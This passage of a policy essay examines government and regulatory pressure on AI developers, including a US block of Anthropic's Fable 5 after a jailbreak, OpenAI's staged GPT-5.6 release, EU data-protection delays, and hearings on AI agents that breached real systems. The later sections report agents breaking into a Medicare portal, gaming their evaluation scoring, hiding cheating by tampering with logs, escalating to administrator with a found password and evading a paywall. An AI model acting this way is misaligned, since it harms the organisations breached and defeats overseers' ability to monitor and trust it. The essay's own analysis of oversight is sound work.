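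Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding work, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Customers lost some usefulness for very little extra security if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, but if officials are right, the classifier closed a gap in the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model.

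Anthropic's wider commitments may outlast the classifier. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for their research. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could produce the same results.

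Anthropic had good reasons to settle besides the lost sales. It had filed for a stock-market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its models could deter investors. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording fits a licensing system, which Trump's order of 2 June rules out.

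### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but never ordered it to. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the company would comply. OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick still called Altman that day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, he advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off.

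OpenAI went ahead with the preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds milder than the customer-by-customer approval in Altman's memo to staff. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives said the company sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but they couldn't share how officials decided.

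OpenAI also said in the announcement that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. It accepted the process as a "short-term step" because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's engineers were in Washington to answer questions, and the public release followed on 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports a later interview in which he was more positive. He approved of government testing if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. He had an interest in staying on good terms with the officials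 who would review his next model, so his praise is weaker evidence of his views than the objection he published while the limits were in force.

### Did the order against Anthropic make the request to OpenAI credible?

The case for a link rests on five premises:

1. Officials had shown that they would use their power. On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off a competitor's best models within hours.
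2. Officials put GPT-5.6 in the same class. On 13 June Axios quoted an administration official who expected any model at Mythos's level or above to go through the administration. On 25 June a source explained the request to OpenAI by the model's "Mythos-like" capability.
3. The block was still in force, with no end date. When Altman told staff about the preview on 24 June, Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days.
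4. The official who had signed the letter to Anthropic called Altman himself. None of the accounts has Lutnick mentioning export controls, but Altman could hardly have forgotten them.
5. OpenAI then did something that it openly said it would rather not do.

The first three premises are well supported, and together they make it likely that OpenAI saw a refusal as risky. They don't establish that officials would have treated OpenAI as they treated Anthropic. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, and Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. Blocking a second leading developer would also have hurt American businesses more than blocking one. Kessler later testified that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in Trump's order. His remark is the closest thing to official confirmation of the threat, but he made it after GPT-5.6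 went on sale.

The third premise matters because OpenAI had to guess how long a block would last. If it had expected a block to last 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic did, a full 13-day delay would have been worthwhile only if it cut the risk of a block by more than 72 percentage points (13 divided by 18, leaving out fixed costs and rivals' gains). For a 60-day block, a cut of 22 points would have been enough. A preview costs less than a full delay because some customers are already paying, so the real thresholds were lower.

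OpenAI might have staged the release anyway. The source who spoke to Axios said the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before 12 June, and the order of 2 June had already proposed a partner stage. In April, OpenAI had limited an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders (Particle.news, *White House Weighs Controlled Mythos Access as OpenAI Launches Vetted Cyber Model*). It also gave a safety reason of its own for phasing the release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber risk, but the company thought that tests could not capture every way people might use it.

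This explains why there was a partner stage better than it explains the form that stage took. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a specialist tool with looser restrictions, so its limited release is weak evidence of plans for a flagship model meant for ChatGPT. Early talks with officials also don't show that OpenAI had agreed to a limited launch before 12 June. A company worried about misuse has its own reasons to vet customers, but those reasons don't explain letting the White House approve them one by one.

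Most likely, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 with some caution in any case, and the order against Anthropic made OpenAI accept government control over the first customers. The order may also have lengthened the preview. A launch plan dated before 12 June would settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Speed and published criteria

Critics of these decisions objected most to the lack of published criteria. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether he had tested other models against the same standard and what would lead him to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 statute sets out for identifying emerging technologies.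 Gizmodo warned that developers would hesitate for fear of crossing an "ill-defined red line". Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst cited by thezvi, had argued in the case of Mythos that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process written into law, and it objected that this order had not followed one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also called for a predictable process, but questioned whether governments should intervene at all. The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

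The defence is that officials had to act quickly. They believed a model with dangerous hacking abilities was open to the public and that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Writing a rule could have taken months. Mayer Brown, which is critical of the legal reasoning, accepts that the department used the tools it had and could still write more tailored controls later. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

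Urgency can justify the first letter better than 18 days without published criteria. Once the models were offline, the immediate danger had passed, and officials had time to publish the criteria for bringing them back, even if they kept the technical details secret. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau, once it knows which technical features worry it, could do this by adding them to a temporary category on the export-control list, where every developer could read them.

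The defence is weaker still for GPT-5.6, which was not yet publicly available and which officials had known about for weeks. With a written standard, OpenAI could have known which tests the model had to pass and how long the preview would last, and other developers would have had the same information before their own launches.

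## AI models delayed or withheld in Europe

European regulators were interrupting AI products three years before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, usually over personal data rather than hacking. Their main tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018 and which Britain kept almost unchanged when it left. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and it must tell people how it uses their data and let them object. These duties are awkward for AI companies because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about people who have never dealt with the developer. National authorities can order a company to stop using the data, even provisionally, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

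### Counting the delays

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It counts models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause in each case.

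The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product, which leaves three unaccounted for.

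The 68 cases are roughly the sum of 11% and 7% of 375, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. Regulation would have delayed or kept out about 8% of releases in the EU if all 12 cases without a regulatory label were there, and 11% if none were.

Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any models, a result Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. This is weak reassurance about the Act, because the data ended before the Commission could enforce it.

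The percentages don't measure how long people waited, because they count a model that arrived a week late the same as one that never came. The longest wait for a leading model was for Claude 3 Opus, which reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days after American users. It was Anthropic's best model in early 2024 and ranked first at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of many tests. Software developers in the EU could build on it from the first day. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

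Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies held back no public releases from Europe, though they gave some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI offers two explanations for the decline. The companies grew from research groups into businesses with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators explained how the law applied to language models. If the second explanation is right, clarifying the law reduced delays without weakening it. GovAI adds that American national-security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access.

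### What the count can't show

The method is weakest at assigning causes, because companies explain their own delays. Blaming a regulator is more flattering than admitting that a product wasn't ready, and Meta was campaigning against European rules while it withheld models. A company that wants good relations with a regulator may also do the opposite and give a technical excuse for a delay that regulation caused.

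Regulation can also delay a release when the developer does not fear a block. One company may need six weeks to write a risk assessment that the law requires, while another may have its paperwork ready but hold back because it fears that an authority will order it to stop. Both would be among the 56 cases, but only the second is an anticipatory response.

Measuring European delays against US release dates misses some of the effects of European law. If a company delays a model everywhere because of a European rule, the measured European delay is zero. The count also misses models that launch on time after the company has removed a feature or changed its training data. It may exaggerate what European users lost, because it gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The study leaves out xAI, Apple and the Chinese developers, and has not gone through formal peer review.

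Comparing the EU with the UK is more informative about threats, because their data-protection laws are so similar. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its authorities enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify it. If so, the same legal text carried a higher probability of a block in the earlier calculation. But some EU delays happened because products lacked support for some languages, and a company can launch in Britain in English alone. The gap is also only about 15 releases, and Meta, whose own rates differ by 11 points, could account for much of it.

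Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, overstated the findings by opening with the claim that the rules are "stalling AI adoption". GovAI counted releases, not use, and 89% of them reached the EU on time. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, more carefully told the same outlet that policymakers should treat delayed access as a drawback when they design rules. They should, but they also need to know what each delay achieved, which requires looking at individual cases.

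### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to others. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data and, above all, had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023).

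The authority's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and it would have lapsed unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was complying. It blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to IRIS Legal Observations. As with Fable 5 three years later, the order restricted how the company could treat one group, and the company found it simplest to switch the product off.

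A month without Italian users would have cost OpenAI little, but it had good reason to settle quickly because other countries might copy Italy. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. The conditions covered what OpenAI told people, its legal basis for using their data, and the rights of users and of people who had never used ChatGPT, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* press notice. The Garante also asked for age checks, on a longer timetable. In mid-April the EU's data-protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, which added to the risk of action in other countries.

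ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people across the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also began asking Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI did not change the model and did not have to retrain it without the disputed data.

The Garante's formal case against OpenAI took much longer and achieved less. In November 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Legal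 scholars cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* say the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Nine months before the fine, OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users, which normally puts the Irish regulator in charge.

The provisional order led within four weeks to all the changes that users received, and nearly three years of formal procedure added nothing that survived. Supporters of quick action can count that as a success, though critics of government by threat are right that OpenAI gave way to legal claims no court has tested. The changes were useful and cheap to make, so the outcome still looks good for the public on balance.

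### Bard, Meta and Grok before the Irish regulator

Google, Meta and X run their European businesses from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually leads their data protection oversight for the whole EU. Between 2023 and 2024 it intervened with each of them over AI without waiting for a final decision.

In May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, to about 180 countries but not to the EU, where it planned to launch in mid-June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) then announced that Google had told it about the launch but had not supplied a detailed briefing or a data-protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data and how the company will reduce them. Google postponed the launch. The DPC had not publicly threatened a ban, but Italy had shown two months earlier that a European authority could block a chatbot.

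Bard arrived in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks later than Google had planned and nine weeks after its wide release elsewhere. Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and it promised the DPC a review three months after launch. These were real changes, although Google might have made some of them anyway. But in September 2024 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model that powered Bard at its European launch.

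Meta made larger and longer-lasting concessions. In May 2024 it told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts unless they objected. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta agreed to wait after the DPC, acting for the other European authorities, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked it to. The DPC's request had no legal force, but the regulator had fined Meta a record €1.2 billion the year before over data transfers to the United States, so Meta had little reason to doubt that it would act. Meta called the delay a setback for European innovation and postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI.

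Meta announced in September 2024, three months after pausing, that it would go ahead in Britain with a simpler objection form. It made the same decision for the EU in April 2025, ten months after the pause. The DPC had meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, whether a company could train models on personal data without consent. The board answered in December 2024 that it sometimes could. In the EU, Meta began training on 27 May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier form, more time to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data.

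Meta stopped the same project on the same day in Britain and the EU, under nearly identical laws, but the pause lasted three months in Britain and ten in the EU. This supports GovAI's view that slow clarification caused much of the EU delay. A cautious regulator could answer that the EU process produced an opinion that applies to every developer, while Britain's settled only Meta's case. Meta still required Europeans to opt out instead of asking for their consent, which was the complainants' main concern. A consumer group tried to stop the training in a German court and lost.

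The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) took stronger action against X, formerly Twitter. X had been using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, and many users discovered this in July 2024 when they found a setting that allowed it by default. In early August the DPC asked the Irish High Court to suspend, restrict or forbid the use of the data, the first time it had used this power. X called the application unwarranted and said it singled the company out, but within days it agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made the agreement permanent, and the DPC dropped the case.

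X gave up using about 12 weeks of Europeans' posts to train Grok without a ruling against it. Grok remained available in Europe, and xAI released the next version, Grok-2, in mid-August. Counting only late releases would miss this case, even though the regulator obtained a lasting promise. It is hard to say how much the promise protected people, because outsiders can't check what data a company has used to train a model. The settlement also left the main legal question open, and in April 2025 the DPC began a wider inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

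### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The Garante used its provisional power again in January 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). It had much less leverage this time, because a company with no Italian staff, offices or paying customers had little to lose by ignoring it. The companies had replied to its first questions by saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order, for reasons that nobody made clear.

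The ICO reported on 8 October 2026 that DeepSeek had since made or promised changes to how it handles personal data, as had nine other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programme had started with 11 companies, but the ICO paused its talks with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into Grok, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

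The ICO got these promises through supervision, without a public order or a missed launch. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the weaknesses the ICO found. Some companies could not show that they needed all the personal data they collected, or used vague phrases such as "training data may incidentally include personal data". They agreed to rewrite their privacy policies, reassess their legal grounds and supply evidence that their safeguards worked. The ICO says it will monitor progress.

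Much of the programme concerns documents, and a better privacy policy does not remove anyone's data from a model. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* was openly sceptical and asked what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The demand for evidence about safeguards is more promising, since a developer that has to prove a filter works may discover that it doesn't. Until the ICO publishes its findings, the programme mainly shows that a regulator can get promises from almost a whole industry without delaying a product.

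In September 2026 Apple launched Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU. Users there can still use it on Macs, and ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that British users got it. The obstacle is the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to rivals. Apple claims that European officials read the law as giving any company's AI system almost unlimited access to a user's phone, including the power to send messages and make purchases. It says it needs time to build protections, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, a Czech report. The same report relays a spokesman's reply to Reuters that Apple alone decided to hold Siri AI back.

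An assistant that can read messages and spend money is a serious security risk if an outsider controls it. But Apple would also prefer not to share its phones with competing assistants, and security is the argument most likely to win over its customers. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, thinks the company is delaying to put pressure on the Commission and hopes frustrated customers will lobby it. If he is right, the threat comes from the company, which is withholding a product to change what the regulator does. He called a wait of about five months the best case, according to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*.

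### Which delays bought a safeguard

| Case | What the authority did | What the company gave up | Time lost | What users got in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Provisional order | Its service in one country | 4 weeks | Clearer notices, a way to refuse training, an age check |
| Bard, EU, 2023 | Publicly noted missing documents | Its planned launch date | About 4 weeks | More control over data, a later review |
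| Meta, EU, 2024 | Asked it to wait | Training on public posts | 11 months | Easier objection, more notice, less identifying data |
| Grok, EU, 2024 | Applied to the High Court | About 12 weeks of users' posts | None | A permanent promise about those posts |
| Siri AI, EU, 2026 | Applied competition law | Launch on phones, tablets and watches | Still running | Nothing yet |

A delay led to a safeguard when the authority asked for something the company could finish. OpenAI had a list of requirements and a deadline, and Google knew which documents were missing. Both were back on schedule, or close to it, within about a month. Meta faced an open legal question that engineering could not settle, so it spent most of its 11-month delay waiting for regulators to agree among themselves. It could probably have made its improvements in three months, as it did in Britain.

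Withholding a product did not always protect Europeans. A month after its pause on training, Meta said that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September excluded individuals and companies based in the EU from using its image-reading versions, except for people using a finished product that someone else had built on them. The exclusion reduced Meta's legal risk but did not protect anyone's photographs. A French customer could use an American company's app with the model inside it, while a French start-up could not build a competing one.

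Keeping a model out of Europe is a particularly poor remedy for complaints about training. If a developer has already trained a model on a person's data, blocking the model in that person's country stops the person from using it but doesn't remove the data's influence on the model sold elsewhere. The undertaking on Grok at least dealt with the data.

None of the European authorities in these cases tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so the safeguards they obtained were notices, choices and limits on data. Companies can add these to a finished product in days or weeks. Reducing a dangerous ability without making the model worse at ordinary work is harder, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 showed. A regulator that demanded it would probably cause a longer delay than Italy's four weeks.

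## What public hearings and open proceedings add

Publicity can prompt officials to act, as in 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority opened its inquiry into ChatGPT after reading about a data leak in the press. It can also put pressure on a company while officials are still deciding what to do. In the autumn of 2026, politicians in Australia and the United States questioned AI developers at public hearings about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. None of the bodies holding these hearings could block a model on its own, so any effect came mainly from publicity and fear of what might follow.

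### How publicity can work before a decision

A hearing or a public filing can influence a developer in six ways:

- It sets a date. A company that has to answer questions on a certain day has a reason to fix what it can before then.
- It makes lying riskier. Lying under oath is a crime in the United States, and the Australian parliament can punish a witness who misleads it. Parliamentary privilege also protects Australian witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence, which should make them franker.
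- It can bring out documents. These are harder to polish than testimony, because people wrote them for another purpose.
- It lets outsiders, such as former employees, independent testers and competitors, contradict the company.
- It informs customers and investors, who can take their money elsewhere without waiting for a law.
- It leaves a record for later cases. A lawyer suing OpenAI could quote sworn testimony from New York. Australian courts generally can't use evidence given to parliament to attack a witness's honesty or to draw conclusions against a company, so the protection that encourages frankness also limits what a later court can do with it.

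A change counts as an effect of a hearing only if the company made it after learning of the hearing and had no other equally good reason to make it. Few changes from the autumn of 2026 meet both conditions, because the companies were also dealing with new incidents, lawsuits and investigations.

### Australia's hearing on the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but told the agency responsible for Medicare only on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's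 office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. On 27 September the head of a parliamentary inquiry into AI said the inquiry had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to the committee on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

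Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it shouldn't. As a result, the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack the week before, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days had passed between OpenAI's own records of the hack and its email. The hearing may have contributed to the faster notice, since OpenAI probably knew by then that it would face questions. But Albanese's public anger gave it the same reason to hurry, and OpenAI had probably begun work on the monitoring system after the Hugging Face incident, since a company would struggle to build one in the nine days between the summons and the hearing.

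At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025, and the company was setting up a local task force on the risks of more capable AI. He also supported compulsory reporting of breaches, but OpenAI had asked the US Congress for incident-reporting rules a month earlier, so that position didn't come from the hearing. Public distrust also predated the hearing. Pearlman cites an August survey, taken before Australians knew about the breach, in which 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

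The session was open, although Kwon gave reporters only a short statement and took no questions. It is unclear whether the committee also heard evidence in private. Seven weeks later, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They were awkward for the government too, because they show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. In its email, OpenAI told the agency that a model had "identified" a "security vulnerability", and offered a briefing. That reads more like a researcher's bug report than an admission of a break-in. Without the documents, the public would have had to rely mainly on Kwon's apology.

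According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, and said OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The inquiry may therefore have been able to question OpenAI about the breach only because OpenAI had reported it.

Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the competitor Anthropic, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach in Australia, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report relaying Axios, describes other incidents that Anthropic had recently found. In one, a test model sent false visa applications to the US State Department, and in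 another Claude reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police. The report dates the discovery to late September but doesn't give the date Anthropic notified the authorities, which is needed to check whether the company met Orr's standard.

### New York's ten-hour hearing

The New York City Council held its hearing the day before the one in Sydney. Council speaker Julie Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta had accepted earlier. If Menin's account is right, the three companies clearly gave way to a threat, though it secured only their attendance. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the city was pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight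 hearing* (2026).

The companies chose their own witnesses. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). When Menin pressed them, none of the four would estimate the risk of a catastrophe. An oath doesn't help much with that question, because a witness who declines to give a number hasn't said anything false.

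The former employees were much more direct. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI systems. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that American companies were building an adversary of their own. The council could not check forecasts like these, but it could compare them with the companies' answers. Menin also invited current staff to come forward on the record or in confidence. Insiders who would lose their jobs by speaking publicly need to be able to speak in confidence, so even an open inquiry may depend on some secrecy.

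The company witnesses described safety measures they already had, and no company seems to have announced a new safeguard because of the hearing. This isn't surprising, since a city has little influence over when companies release models. The council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News, but no change to a model can be tied to them.

The record will probably outlast the news coverage. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) has a searchable transcript of all ten hours and 106 speakers, along with 45 documents that were before the council. A state legislator or plaintiff's lawyer can now look up what OpenAI's witness said about a safeguard and compare it with what the company says later.

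### The Senate's questions and the FTC's subpoenas

On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its own assessment of the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to work out how to fool the system scoring their performance, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two weeks later US Senator Josh Hawley cited these findings when he opened an investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

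Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the evaluations continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment can't settle that, because it did not establish when OpenAI found out and covered mainly 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorised boards since May. Hawley also complained that the reviewers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Independent reviewers can contest a company's account only as far as the company allows, unless someone with legal powers takes over.

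Hawley asked OpenAI for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. His subcommittee held its hearing the day before, on 30 September, so senators may not have had OpenAI's answers by then. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers since. Altman declined to attend this hearing as well, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

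The witnesses were therefore outsiders. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that the agents had spent days hiding how they cheated, including by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called for independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Such evaluation would start well before the partner stage, when Trump's June order offers a review. He also warned that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that people could not fully understand, which makes monitoring harder. Senators could hardly have got this from a company's written replies, but nobody from OpenAI was there to dispute it or explain what the company had since fixed.

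As Hawley's investigation opened, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A company is unlikely to settle on such a broad position in a day, so Hawley's letter probably didn't prompt it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

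The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger tools and uses them mostly in private. It opened its investigation of AI companies in the summer but did not confirm it until 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent legally binding demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. They cover incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With both marketing and internal records, the agency can check whether a company told customers its systems were safer than its staff believed.

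The agency reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives too. The FTC takes testimony in its own investigations and has no power to summon witnesses for Congress, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggested that it could compel testimony there. The public may see none of this evidence unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement. Outsiders can't tie any change in the companies' conduct to the investigation without knowing when the companies first heard of it.

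### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A witness at a hearing, by contrast, can often stay silent on a subject nobody asks about.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, published in late October, that it had delayed the main training of a new model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the model's weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Four models had also reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected.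 One found a stored password, made itself an administrator of another organisation's system and gained access to a person's private data.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had not previously disclosed these incidents, which seems at least partly wrong. CNA had reported by 10 September that Anthropic had acknowledged breaches by its agents, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first disclosure to 30 July. The prospectus may have added details such as the length of the sessions. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month* also mentions a case in which Claude got round a paywall to obtain voter numbers for the state of Georgia. Anthropic had announced in August, before it published the prospectus, that it had suspended some security tests and riskier training environments.

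The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing grew in the weeks before publication, from about 80 pages in an earlier version (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*) to about 94 in the published one (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). In between, Anthropic testified at two hearings, received the FTC's demands and dealt with new incidents. The securities regulator may also have asked for changes, as it often does, so the extra pages can't be attributed to any one of these.

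A longer disclosure isn't necessarily a franker one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi objects that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has reason to list every risk to avoid lawsuits, but also to describe each one calmly so that it doesn't frighten buyers. It is also unclear whether investors reacted to the incidents, because the fall of about 4% on prediction markets that thezvi mentions followed disappointing revenue figures.

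The training delay came before the prospectus made it public, so the publicity did not cause it. But Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares for months, and a company about to sell shares has more reason to protect its most valuable asset from theft.

### The case for closed review, and the case against

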